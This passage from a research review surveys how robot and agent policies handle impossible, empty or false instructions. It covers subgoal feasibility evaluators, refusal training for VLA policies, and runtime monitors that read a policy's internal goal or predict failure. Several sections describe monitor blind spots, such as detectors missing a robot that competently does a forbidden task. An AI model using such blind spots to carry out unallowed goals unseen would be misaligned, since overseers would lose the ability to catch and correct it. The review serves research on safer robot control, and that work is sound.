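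With the evaluator attached, Skipper's distance errors for both kinds of impossible target fell significantly, it chose such targets as its next subgoal significantly less often, and it performed better on the new grids. The paper presents these results as curves without summary percentages, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

The second planner, LEAP, commits to a single chain of subgoals, so one impossible link ruins the plan. At an 8% error rate, a chain of three independent targets contains a bad one 22% of the time, and the search for attractive chains raises that figure. On the 12 by 12 sword-and-shield grid, LEAP failed so often that the researchers couldn't analyze the results and moved to an 8 by 8 grid. On that grid and the simpler lava grid, the evaluator reduced the share of impossible subgoals and improved performance on new grids, with a larger gain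 on the lava grid.

Zhao and colleagues made the 50/25/25 mixture their default as a compromise, because it doesn't require knowing in advance which kind of impossible target will be common. On the sword-and-shield grid, where closed-off targets are the main difficulty, Skipper performed best on new grids with an even split between same-episode and other-episode pairs. On the simpler grid, where every impossible target is nonexistent, an even split between same-episode and generated pairs did best. An engineer whose robot cracks eggs knows that closed-off targets will be common, and should probably lean toward pairs from other episodes.

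Dyna, the agent that plans only for training, imagines single moves and updates its value estimates from them. The researchers canceled an update if the evaluator estimated less than a 5% chance that the imagined next state was one step away. This improved Dyna's performance significantly on both grids. When the evaluator wrongly rejects a state, Dyna loses one imagined move, while the other planners need a new proposal from the generator or explore randomly for a while.

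### Beyond the generator's own mistakes

Every sword-and-shield grid can be won, so rejecting a subgoal never meant refusing the task. The experiments show that an agent can reject bad subgoals, but not whether it would recognize an impossible final goal. In principle, the same query would work on the person's goal.

The training data are less well suited to screening a person's requests. The generated pairs come from the same generator that supplies targets during planning, which is ideal for catching that generator's mistakes. But a person's request may be impossible in a way the generator never produced, and the other-episode pairs contain only states the agent has visited. A more demanding test would be to train the evaluator with one generator and then have it judge targets from another.

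Zhao's thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges that its evidence comes from grid worlds and a few planners, and that its methods apply only where the rules of movement stay the same. If a new version of the grid let the agent put the sword down, the evaluator would keep rejecting sword-free targets that had become reachable.

In a grid, a program can tell whether an agent has reached its target by checking whether two states are identical. In a video game or a kitchen, no state repeats exactly, so an engineer has to decide how close counts as arriving. Zhao and colleagues prove that a target standing for a set of states is infeasible only if every state in the set is infeasible. A looser definition of arrival therefore makes the evaluator more permissive, because one reachable state in the set is enough. When the researchers counted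 any cell within one step of the target as arrival, the estimates still converged toward the true distances. They also adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined video-game play, but lacked the computing power to produce results.

There is some evidence that learned reachability can work on robot manipulation. *Dream What I Can* (2026) describes a planner that picks subgoals partly by a learned reachability score. In one recording, the score from a fixed starting moment fell as the arm moved on, then rose again to 0.80 when the arm regrasped the object and came back to within 1.4 cm of its earlier state. This addresses the worry that such scores merely measure elapsed time, since a score of that kind would have kept falling. However, the check covers only states the robot visited, so it gives little evidence about impossible ones.

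*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) instead trains the planner itself to avoid subgoals the agent cannot reach. If the agent fails to reach a subgoal during training, the episode ends, and the agent gets no reward for that attempt or for anything it could have done afterward. The planner thus learns from real failures and needs no separate evaluator. But it has to fail first, which does little harm in a simulator but can cause damage when a real robot handles fragile objects such as eggs.

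### When four goals in five are impossible

Zhao's evaluator learns about impossible targets without attempting them, whereas the agent in *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) learns from its own attempts. The agent is a small language model in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, and each goal combines an instruction with a list of the objects present. The agent must release water on a seed to grow a plant, a grown plant on a baby herbivore to grow a herbivore, and a grown herbivore on a baby carnivore to grow a carnivore.

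In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible, 16% asked the agent to grasp something, 3.2% to grow a plant, 0.7% to grow a herbivore and 0.1% to grow a carnivore. Some impossible goals are easy to spot, such as growing a desk or grasping a rabbit that isn't there. Spotting others requires knowing how the world works. For example, "Grow lion" is possible with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion, but impossible if a bookshelf replaces the water, even though every word in both versions is familiar.

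MAGELLAN feeds the goal to a copy of the language model, and a small network turns the resulting vector into an estimated probability of success. Training compares this estimate with the outcomes of the agent's last 5,000 episodes. The system also keeps older versions of the estimator and measures learning progress as the absolute difference between the current estimate and an older one. If the estimate for a goal has risen from 0.35 to 0.60, its progress is 0.25, and the agent will practice it often. A mastered goal that stays at 0.98 and an impossible goal that stays at 0.01 both have zero progress, so a refusal rule would have to use the probability instead, much as AdaGoal needs the mean value as well as the spread.

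Gaven and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals. Among the methods without expert-made goal groups, only MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success in all four possible categories. They compared its success estimates with actual success on goals not used in training. Averaged over training, the error was 0.01 for grasping, 0.05 for plants, 0.08 for herbivores and 0.30 for carnivores, with a mean of 0.11. A method that kept a separate record for each goal had a mean error of 0.53 because it had no estimate for new goals and defaulted to 0.

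MAGELLAN tended to overestimate the agent's ability on carnivores, the rarest and hardest goals. A safeguard would fail there, but the mean does not show this. The mean also covers only the four possible categories, so it does not measure how reliably the estimator would reject an impossible goal. The evidence on that point is a map of the estimator's internal vectors, in which impossible goals were grouped by what was missing, such as water or a plant, but a few possible carnivore goals appeared among them.

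Obtaining these estimates takes many episodes. At least 20% of the agent's 500,000 episodes used a randomly drawn goal, and 80% of those goals were impossible, so at least roughly 80,000 episodes had goals that could not be achieved. Zhao's evaluator instead gets its impossible examples by pairing moves it has already recorded with new targets. This works because a program can check any recorded state against any target, which is harder when the goal is a sentence.

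An estimator that learns from outcomes also confuses goals the agent cannot reach yet with goals no agent could reach. Gaven and colleagues tested an agent whose estimator and policy shared trainable weights. It never mastered the carnivore goals, and its estimator grouped them with the impossible ones. This may be acceptable in a deployed agent, which would fail at those goals either way. During training, however, an agent that refused every goal with a low estimate would stop collecting the attempts that could raise the estimate.

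## Robot policies given impossible or empty instructions

MAGELLAN's estimator trained mostly on impossible goals, but a VLA policy such as π0.5 usually learns only from successful demonstrations. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested what six such policies do when the instruction is empty, meaningless or impossible.

### Ten tasks in one kitchen

The test used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the plate. All ten tasks share the same objects and layout, so only the instruction indicates which one the person wants. Each policy ran under each instruction from the same 200 starting scenes, which had slightly different object positions, and with the same random seeds. Any consistent difference in a policy's behavior therefore comes from the instruction.

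The usual LIBERO score records only whether the robot completed the task assigned to the scene. Jang and colleagues checked all ten tasks after every step and sorted the runs into four outcomes: the robot completed a task, touched something without completing a task, moved at least 5 cm without touching anything, or never started. Only the last counts as declining.

With an empty instruction, none of the six policies declined in any of its 200 runs, and five often completed a task nobody had requested. The table shows how often each policy completed the assigned task with the real instruction, and how often it completed any of the ten tasks with no instruction.

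| Policy | Assigned task, real instruction | Any task, empty instruction | Any task, "do something" | Any task, "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (researchers' version) | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (official) | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

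Each policy favored one or two tasks. With an empty instruction, π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 runs, while the official GR00T most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet. SmolVLA rarely completed a task, but its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 runs.

With an empty instruction, the researchers' version of GR00T completed one of the ten tasks in 63.0% of runs, but the scene's assigned task in only 6.5%. The usual score counts only the assigned task, so it would make the policy look nearly inactive.

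The two GR00T policies also received sentences that named objects in the kitchen but asked for something the arm cannot do, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Both policies began to act in every run. The researchers' version completed a kitchen task in 61.0% of runs and the official one in 73.0%. The researchers' version behaved much the same when the sentences named absent objects, such as a banana or a refrigerator. It completed a task in 63.5% of those runs and never held still.

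When the instruction named a different real task in the same scene, these two policies carried out that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs. The instruction determined which task they performed, but not whether they started. A person who had watched either robot carry out ordinary requests would have no reason to expect it to start regardless of the instruction.

All of these results come from one simulated kitchen with harmless tasks, and the tests with impossible actions cover only two policies that share an architecture.

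### No examples of holding still

Jang and colleagues trace the behavior to the training data. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed the task, and the policy learns to output the demonstrated action for every input. Some data pipelines also delete the steps in which the robot does not move. The training data therefore contain no empty instructions and no examples in which the right response is to stay still.

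Training may also do little to teach a policy to use the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a VLA policy trained on images without instructions. It succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image almost determined what to do.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested whether robot policies follow instructions in LIBERO-Object, where the layout of each scene indicates the task. When asked for a different object that was visible and within reach, the four policies went to the scene's usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and to the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a physical robot, π0.5 picked up the usual object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. Simple classifiers could still recover the requested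 object from the policies' internal vectors with high accuracy, so evidence that a policy encodes a request does not show that the arm will follow it.

An earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), showed similar behavior when the object itself was missing. The researchers gave the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm closed on empty air where the dressing usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same motion. Moving the object by more than 0.2 units reduced the success of two policies, OpenVLA and π0, to zero. The researchers conclude that the policies mostly replay memorized motions.

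The examples with nonsense text are less general than they look. Jiang and colleagues found that replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered the success of π0.5 from 98.2% to 64.9% in LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% in LIBERO-Goal. The results from Jang and colleagues show that in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 mostly does one of the other nine tasks rather than declining to act.

### A written rule, a gate and retraining

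The simplest safeguard is to block the robot's motion whenever the instruction is empty. Jang and colleagues calculated that this would have prevented 188 unrequested tasks in their runs of π0.5. It would not have blocked the 180 tasks the policy completed when told "do something" or the 173 it completed when told "xxx", because those instructions are not empty. The researchers tested three remedies that might cover such cases.

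The first was a written rule, "if no task is given do not move", placed before the instruction. None of the six policies held still in any run, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. The rule seems to have acted as part of the task description. For SmolVLA, it also reduced success on real instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

The second remedy is a gate that compares the policy's plans with and without the instruction. It works as follows.

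1. At the start of a run, ask the policy for its first planned actions twice, from the same images and random seed, once with the instruction and once with an empty one.
2. Measure the distance d between the two plans, after dividing each component of the action by its typical spread.
3. If d is above a threshold τ, let the policy act for the rest of the run. Otherwise, hold the arm still until the run ends.

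Plans also vary with the random seed, so the threshold τ must allow for this. For each of 50 scenes, the researchers generated ten plans from the same real instruction, which gives 45 pairs per scene. They set τ at the 95th percentile of the 2,250 distances between paired plans. For their version of GR00T, τ was 1.179. The median distance was 0.227 for "do something", 0.175 for "xxx" and 2.670 for real instructions, and the gate separated the first two from real instructions almost perfectly.

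| Policy | Success, no remedy | Success, written rule | Held still on non-task text, gate | Success, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 66.0–100% | 73.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (researchers' version) | 92.5% | 88.0% | 98.5–100% | 91.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (official) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 99.0–100% | 97.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 96.0–100% | 95.5% |
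| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 100% | 67.5% |

The gate worked for five policies but failed for π0.5. It wrongly stopped π0.5 on 22.0% of valid instructions and let through 10.5% of runs with "do something" and 34.0% with "xxx". The threshold τ is a 95th percentile computed from the noise among plans for one instruction. It does not bound how far a valid or meaningless instruction will move the plan, so it does not limit either kind of error. Conformal calibration would instead set the threshold from held-out scores for either valid or meaningless instructions.

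The false alarms for π0.5 fell mostly on three tasks, including the one it does most often with no instruction. This problem may be inherent to the method, because a policy that puts the bowl on the plate by default will barely change its plan when asked to do so, and the gate will classify the request as empty. Jang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the gate measures whether an instruction changes the first actions, not whether the instruction is valid. If so, "eat the cream cheese" would pass whenever it sends the arm somewhere other than its default. They ran the gate only on real instructions, an empty one, "do something" and "xxx", so its behavior on impossible requests is unknown.

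The gate also has to be applied at the start of a run. For the researchers' version of GR00T, plans for two different real instructions were within τ of each other 11.1% of the time at the first step and 94.6% by step 75, so a gate applied that late would stop almost every valid run.

The third remedy was to retrain the policy. Jang and colleagues continued training a GR00T policy on 200 demonstrations. Each training example had a 15% chance that its instruction would be replaced with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, in which case the correct action was to hold still. They trained three policies this way, with different random seeds. The policies completed no task in 1,800 runs with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", and they kept their success on real instructions.

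Whether the arm stayed still depended on the seed. Across the non-task texts, including new sentences such as "the sky is blue", the first policy stayed within 5 cm in 87.5% to 100% of runs, the second in 1.0% to 57.0% and the third in 25.0% to 81.0%. In most of the other runs, the arm drifted slowly without touching anything, which is a much smaller problem than performing an unrequested task. The third policy's median drift was 4.3 to 5.4 cm, so its score depends heavily on the choice of a 5 cm limit.

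The policies did much worse when the instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen. All three started moving in every run and completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs, compared with 63.5% without the retraining. The retraining had taught them to hold still when the text did not look like a task, so they still acted on instructions that did, such as "open the refrigerator door".

This happened because, in the training examples, the text alone determined whether the arm should move, so the policies could learn the correct response without comparing the text with the image. Whether "pick up the banana" is a reasonable request depends on whether there is a banana in the kitchen, so a check on the text alone cannot judge it. Similarly, a score computed from the goal embedding alone does not show whether the storeroom door is locked.

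### Failures that look like refusals

A robot that does not complete an impossible task may have declined it or tried and failed. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) built *ConflictVLA-Bench* to distinguish these cases. They altered LIBERO instructions so that each contradicted itself, named an absent object, assumed a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. They ran eight VLA policies on 1,413 altered instructions, and paired each run with one in which the same policy started from the same state but received the valid instruction.

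Every policy completed the original task less often after the change. π0.5's success rate fell from 94.5% to 77.2%, so it usually still did the familiar task despite the false instruction. OpenVLA's fell from 78.7% to 22.5%, which could suggest that it often declined the instruction.

The researchers then looked only at pairs in which the policy succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the altered one. They measured how far the gripper moved toward the original object, as a fraction of how far it moved in the successful run. The average was 68.7% for OpenVLA and ranged from 58.6% to 74.1% across the eight policies. The average size of the arm's movements fell by only 13.3% to 37.0%. If the policies had been declining the altered instructions, the approach should have been close to zero and the reduction close to 100%. The researchers call this pattern "Failed Persistence". Individual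 runs varied widely, so in some failures the policy may have come closer to stopping.

They also added a sentence asking the policies to check the task's premises and not to act if they found a conflict. For π0-FAST, this lowered completion of the original task under false premises by 20.8 percentage points, but it also lowered success on valid tasks by 38.8 points. No policy changed in the intended direction on every measure of behavior. The written rule also failed in the kitchen tests, so these policies seem unable to use a condition in the instruction to decide whether to act.

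If a robot policy had explicit outputs for declining, its refusals would be easy to count. The controller in *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers*, a 2026 paper on robot control from a top-down view, can end an episode by declaring that obstacles block every path or that a requested object does not exist.

### A "not found" action

An agent that can decline may do so too early. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that move through scans of real buildings to find an object, such as a plate in the kitchen. People often get such instructions wrong. The paper cites a psychological study in which people misremembered an object's location in about one in seven trials.

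The researchers used a language model to replace the target in valid instructions with a plausible object that was not in the room, and an image model to check that the object was absent. Each false instruction is paired with a valid one that has the same starting point and room, so half of the instructions are valid. The agent must go to the room, search it and answer "found" or "not found".

Su and colleagues added a "not found" action to DUET, an existing navigation agent that learns from example routes. They report that such an addition can make agents stop before they have searched enough. They attribute this to the training examples. There are many reasonable ways to search a room, and the examples don't mark when a search is complete, so an agent that imitates them learns an unreliable rule for stopping.

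In buildings it had not seen, DUET reached the right room in 53.8% of episodes, and in 33.8% of all episodes it also gave the right answer. Its answer was therefore right in about 63% of the episodes in which it reached the room. An agent that always answered "found" on arrival would be right about half the time.

The paper's own agent, ROAM, uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to search it. The language model may answer "not found" only after meeting a stopping rule, such as having no unexplored places left or using up its search budget. With GPT-4o as the language model, ROAM reached the room in 62.6% of episodes and was right in 41.4% of all episodes, or about 66% of those in which it reached the room. The search covered 82.8% of the objects in the room, compared with 69.5% for DUET. This more thorough search produced only slightly better answers.

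Su and colleagues also examined false alarms in the GPT-3.5 version of ROAM, where the agent answered "not found" although the object was there. In 55.7% of these cases the agent had never reached the right room, in 31.0% it had trouble recognizing the object, and in 13.3% it had searched badly. A person told "there is no plate in the kitchen" cannot tell whether the robot searched the kitchen or got lost on the way, unless the robot also reports where it looked.

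### Training on false instructions

Retraining on meaningless text did not teach policies to decline false requests, but others have trained on false requests directly. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) made over 14,000 defective instructions of six kinds for *RationalVLA*. Some name a color, a shape or an object that is not in the scene, and others ask for a motion the arm cannot make, something unsafe or something unrelated to the robot's work. In their system, a vision-language model reads the instruction and the image and outputs one of two special symbols. One passes a description of the task to the robot's controller, and the other stops the controller.

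In the main test, the robot received one defective instruction and then five valid ones with new wording. Acting on the defective instruction can make later tasks fail. For example, when a competing policy was asked to handle an orange block that was not there, it put the red block in the cabinet and could not complete the next task, which needed the red block.

When a defective instruction came first, RationalVLA completed an average of 2.26 of the five tasks, and a system in which GPT-4o screened instructions for a separate controller completed 1.30. Most of that difference seems to come from something other than refusal, because without the defective instruction RationalVLA completed 2.48 tasks and the other system's controller 1.42. The defective instruction therefore lowered each system's score by about 8% or 9%. GPT-4o had no special training for screening, so the comparison provides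 little evidence that trained refusal is better than a separate screen. RationalVLA's clearer advantage was in carrying out valid instructions with unfamiliar wording.

It did worst when the defect was in the motion, the kind most similar to "eat the cream cheese". Its 159 test instructions were new sentences, but they belonged to the same six kinds as the training instructions, so the test doesn't measure how well refusal generalizes to new kinds of falsehood.

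A related system, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, replies in words when it detects a false premise and can suggest an alternative, such as a drawer when the requested bottle is missing. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) report in *Do What?* that it improved detection of false premises by 58.89% and successful responses to them by 27.89% over baselines. The gains reported in the preprint were much larger, at 97.56% and 50.78%, so the published figures are safer to use.

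Training can also teach a policy to hold still when it receives an ordinary instruction for a feasible task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, chose one task to prohibit, such as placing a wine bottle on a rack. They relabeled every step of its demonstrations with a command to keep the arm in place and the gripper unchanged, and trained on these together with normal demonstrations of other tasks. They then let the original policy begin the prohibited task before giving control to the retrained one. The retrained policy completed the task in 1.3% of runs, compared with 99.7% for the original, and never dropped an object. It still succeeded on 96.9% and 93.1% of permitted tasks in two of the three sets of tasks.

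The handover matters because some other retrained policies never turned on a prohibited stove when they controlled the arm from the start, but turned it on in every run when they took over halfway through. A policy that declines a request at the first step may therefore still finish a task that is already underway. Like RationalVLA, the method of Liu and colleagues covers only what its training includes, which in this case is a single named task.

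The best evidence on kinds of falsehood not seen in training comes from models that answer questions about images, not from robots. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to reject one kind of falsehood made it worse at rejecting another. Half of the 12,000 training examples taught the model to reject false claims about valid images. On valid questions about invalid images, which it should decline to answer, its error rate then rose from 0.447 to 0.739. A model trained on that kind of case had an error rate of 0.061. This is one training run, and its results may not carry over to robots.

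If they do, training sets would need to be very broad, because instructions can be wrong in many ways. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) sorts instructions that a robot should decline into three groups: those with no identifiable target, those the robot cannot carry out, and those that assume something the scene contradicts, such as a request to close a drawer that is already closed. None of the systems above has been shown to learn to decline one group from examples of another. As with Text2Motion's invalid skills, a direct test would leave one of RationalVLA's six kinds out of training.

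### Reading the goal inside the policy

Another approach is to infer which goal the policy is pursuing as it acts and compare that with what the person allowed. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tried this with OpenVLA in LIBERO-Goal. They first gave it prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 79% of runs (95 of 120), about as often as it completed tasks it was asked to do (78%). None of the instructions in its training contained a negation.

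The monitor uses a simple classifier to estimate the probability of each possible goal from the policy's internal vector at each step. The score is the log probability of the most likely forbidden goal minus that of the most likely allowed one. For example, if putting the bowl on the stove is forbidden and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.8, while the most likely allowed goal gets 0.1, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. The monitor raises an alarm if the score stays above a conformal threshold for ten steps.

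The monitor flagged all 95 runs in which OpenVLA did the forbidden task and all 25 runs in which OpenVLA completed nothing. The classifier was detecting the goal named in the instruction, which is the same with or without "not". A rule that searched the instruction for the word "not" would have done as well. The researchers count the 25 flags as false alarms because the robot did not do the forbidden task. But OpenVLA completes nothing in about a fifth of runs with ordinary instructions, so many of the 25 were probably failed attempts at the forbidden task.

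A classifier could detect the word "not" in the policy's internal vectors, perfectly in an early layer and with 76% accuracy in a late one, but the word did not lower the estimated probability of the forbidden goal. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that a policy can encode a request without acting on it.

The monitor was more useful when the person changed the instruction partway through a run. OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 35% of 285 runs. The monitor flagged 88% of the runs that did not follow it and 13% of those that did, with an AUROC of 0.94. This AUROC overstates what the internal vectors contribute, because some pairs of tasks were much easier to switch between than others, and a baseline given only the pair and the time of the change reached 0.96. In comparisons within the same pair, the monitor reached 0.88 and the baseline 0.76, though the uncertainty interval for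 the difference just includes zero.

Detectors that look for failing runs did worse in the same comparisons. One that predicts success scored 0.74, and one based on the randomness of the policy's actions scored 0.59. The second flagged only 21% of the forbidden runs, in which the robot competently did the wrong thing, as in CoinRun.

A classifier given only the camera images and the words of the instruction reached 0.87, almost the same as the one given the internal vectors. Someone without access to a policy's weights could therefore build a similar monitor, but they would still have to specify which goals each instruction allows. For "paint the cabinet red", they would have to know already that none of the ten tasks satisfies the request.

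## Novelty and failure scores inside large robot policies

Srivastava and Aqlan's monitor works only if someone lists the goals that each instruction allows. Other detectors need no list and use the vector that a VLA policy computes from its camera images and instruction just before it chooses its actions. Some measure how unusual this vector is, and others measure how closely it resembles vectors from runs that failed. Because the vector reflects the goal, the scene and the robot's progress together, a high score does not show which of them is the problem.

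### Three novelty scores and a trained probe

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, predict failures with random network distillation, the copying error that Yang and colleagues tried in place of disagreement. Their score is

s(o) = ‖ f(h(o)) − g(h(o)) ‖

where o is the robot's current observation, h is the policy's own encoder, g is a fixed random network and f is a network trained to copy g on successful runs.

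This score does not distinguish unfamiliar situations from ones the policy cannot handle. The researchers made some test runs unfamiliar, for example by changing the size of the blocks a robot had to sort and moving the target boxes. Across five tasks, the score's balanced accuracy was 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failed runs a detector flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag.

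The full method, FIPER, also samples a batch of action plans at each step and measures how widely they scatter. It raises an alarm only when both scores are high, which brought balanced accuracy to 0.78, with 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones flagged. When either score could raise the alarm, it flagged essentially every failed run but also 95% of successful ones. Each policy was trained on only one task, so the results do not cover new instructions.

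The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the average training vector, relative to the usual spread in each direction:

D(e) = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

Here e is the policy's last-layer vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of such vectors over the training data. The point agent trained on goals with x between 0 and 10 and y within 0.1 of 0. If its encoder keeps both coordinates, x adds about 0.5 to the score of the goal (3, 8) and y adds about 19,000. But the score uses a single mean and covariance for all the training data, so if the training goals form two separate clusters, a goal halfway between them gets a low score even though the robot never practiced there.

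*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) computes this distance separately for each action in the policy's plan and takes the largest. It adds a second score that rises when successive plans disagree about the steps they share, and raises an alarm if either score is high. Neither score needs examples of failure. For π0.5 on a large simulated benchmark, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.64 for the distance, 0.75 for plan disagreement and 0.72 for the two combined. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its features and plans may look normal. π0.5 ignored instructions this way in the kitchen tests.

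A nearest-neighbor score avoids the problem with clusters. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, use the squared distance from the current vector z to the closest vector z′ in the expert demonstrations:

δ(z) = ‖z − z′‖²

This treats every direction as equally important, so a harmless change in lighting could move z as far as a change of goal. It also requires storing the demonstrations. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a nearest-neighbor detector stored about 3 gigabytes of vectors and took 369 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, while the paper's trained probe took about 1 millisecond.

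A probe is a small network that learns from labeled successes and failures. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, compute

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

where e₁ to e_t are the policy's vectors so far, g is a two-layer network and σ squeezes each output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes s_t up toward t in failed runs and down toward 0 in successful ones. A run that looks bad in 30 of its 40 steps therefore ends with a score near 30. The probe can miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training runs, and someone has to let the robot fail in order to collect them.

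### SAFE on seen and unseen tasks

Gu and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on some tasks recognizes failures on others. They recorded 500 runs of each of three policies (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and held out three tasks at random. They also used SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates two real robots, and held out one of each robot's four tasks. On a physical arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and held out three.

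Failed LIBERO runs last until the time limit, while successful ones end early, so a detector that only counted steps would appear to separate them perfectly. All runs of a task were therefore scored at the length of its shortest run.

The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones, first on seen tasks and then on unseen ones.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE probe | Nearest neighbors | Mahalanobis | Random network distillation |
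|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.82 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.66 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.46 |

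The three competing scores used more information here than usual, because each measured closeness to failed training runs as well as distance from successful ones. They were therefore no longer pure novelty scores.

In simulation, the probe's average AUROC fell only from 0.81 on seen tasks to 0.78 on unseen ones. On the physical arm, it fell from 0.87 to 0.64, losing about 60% of its advantage over chance. At 0.64, the probe ranks a random successful run as riskier than a random failed one more than a third of the time.

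Part of the explanation may be that failures in simulation look alike. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its arm usually moves erratically into odd positions outside the camera's view, and the resulting vectors fall in one region whatever the task. The researchers found no such region on the physical arm and suggest the tasks were too varied for failures to mean the same thing.

The tasks were also new only to the detector. The LIBERO policies had already been fine-tuned on that benchmark, so these goals were within the policies' training distribution. The experiment tests whether signs of failure carry over between tasks, and it provides less evidence about goals that are new to the policy itself.

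A simpler signal would be the policy's confidence in its own actions. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured this for OpenVLA, which assigns a probability to each possible movement. On 100 held-out LIBERO-10 runs, low confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Small probes on the same policy's internal vectors reached 0.61 to 0.64, so those vectors contained at least some information about whether the task would succeed.

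### Larger drops in later tests

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that SAFE learns from misleading labels. If a robot approaches a cup correctly and then drops it, SAFE labels the whole run a failure, including the good approach. They instead marked when each failure began. To save labor, their method first trains a probe on rough labels computed from signs in the policy's actions, such as sudden changes of plan. It then requests exact labels for the runs the probe is least certain about, up to 15% of the runs on seen tasks.

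Both probes were trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven. On unseen tasks, the new probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 for π0 and 0.83 for π0-FAST, compared with 0.86 and 0.91 on seen tasks. SAFE's probe reached 0.68 and 0.70 on the unseen tasks, lower than in its original test, probably because it had three training tasks instead of seven. For OpenVLA, the new probe was at chance on both seen and unseen tasks (0.51 and 0.50).

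For π0, a probe trained only on the rough labels did worse than chance on unseen tasks. Its AUROC was 0.30, so it tended to rank successful runs as riskier than failed ones. π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and its successive plans are then very consistent. A score based on erratic motion is likely to rate these failures as low risk.

Podolinsky and colleagues chose nearly the opposite labels for their probe, VLA-TuG. They marked the steps before a failure as the ones to detect and discarded everything after it, because they wanted the probe to predict failures instead of recognizing them. Prediction seems more useful for deciding whether to continue with a goal. Gemini, a vision-language model, identified the failure times from the videos, so any mistakes it made affect both the training and the test.

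They also varied how new the unseen tasks were. The easiest split held out individual tasks, the next held out new combinations of familiar components, and the hardest held out a whole skill, such as stacking. Their score is the area under the curve of early detections (alarms raised before the failure) against false alarms, up to a false alarm rate of 40%, scaled so that 100 is perfect. Random alarms would score about 20 at best. The table again gives seen tasks first and unseen tasks second.

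| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent version | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 / 47.9 | 75.5 / 34.9 | 85.7 / 40.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 / 47.4 | 74.1 / 51.2 | 70.7 / 29.2 |
| New tasks | 67.9 / 40.2 | 64.6 / 40.4 | 69.6 / 30.6 |
| New combinations | 67.0 / 47.0 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 64.4 / 22.3 |
| New skill | 67.8 / 39.0 | 62.5 / 30.1 | 71.2 / 15.9 |
| Physical robot | 47.6 / 25.8 | 44.5 / 25.1 | 43.0 / 19.6 |

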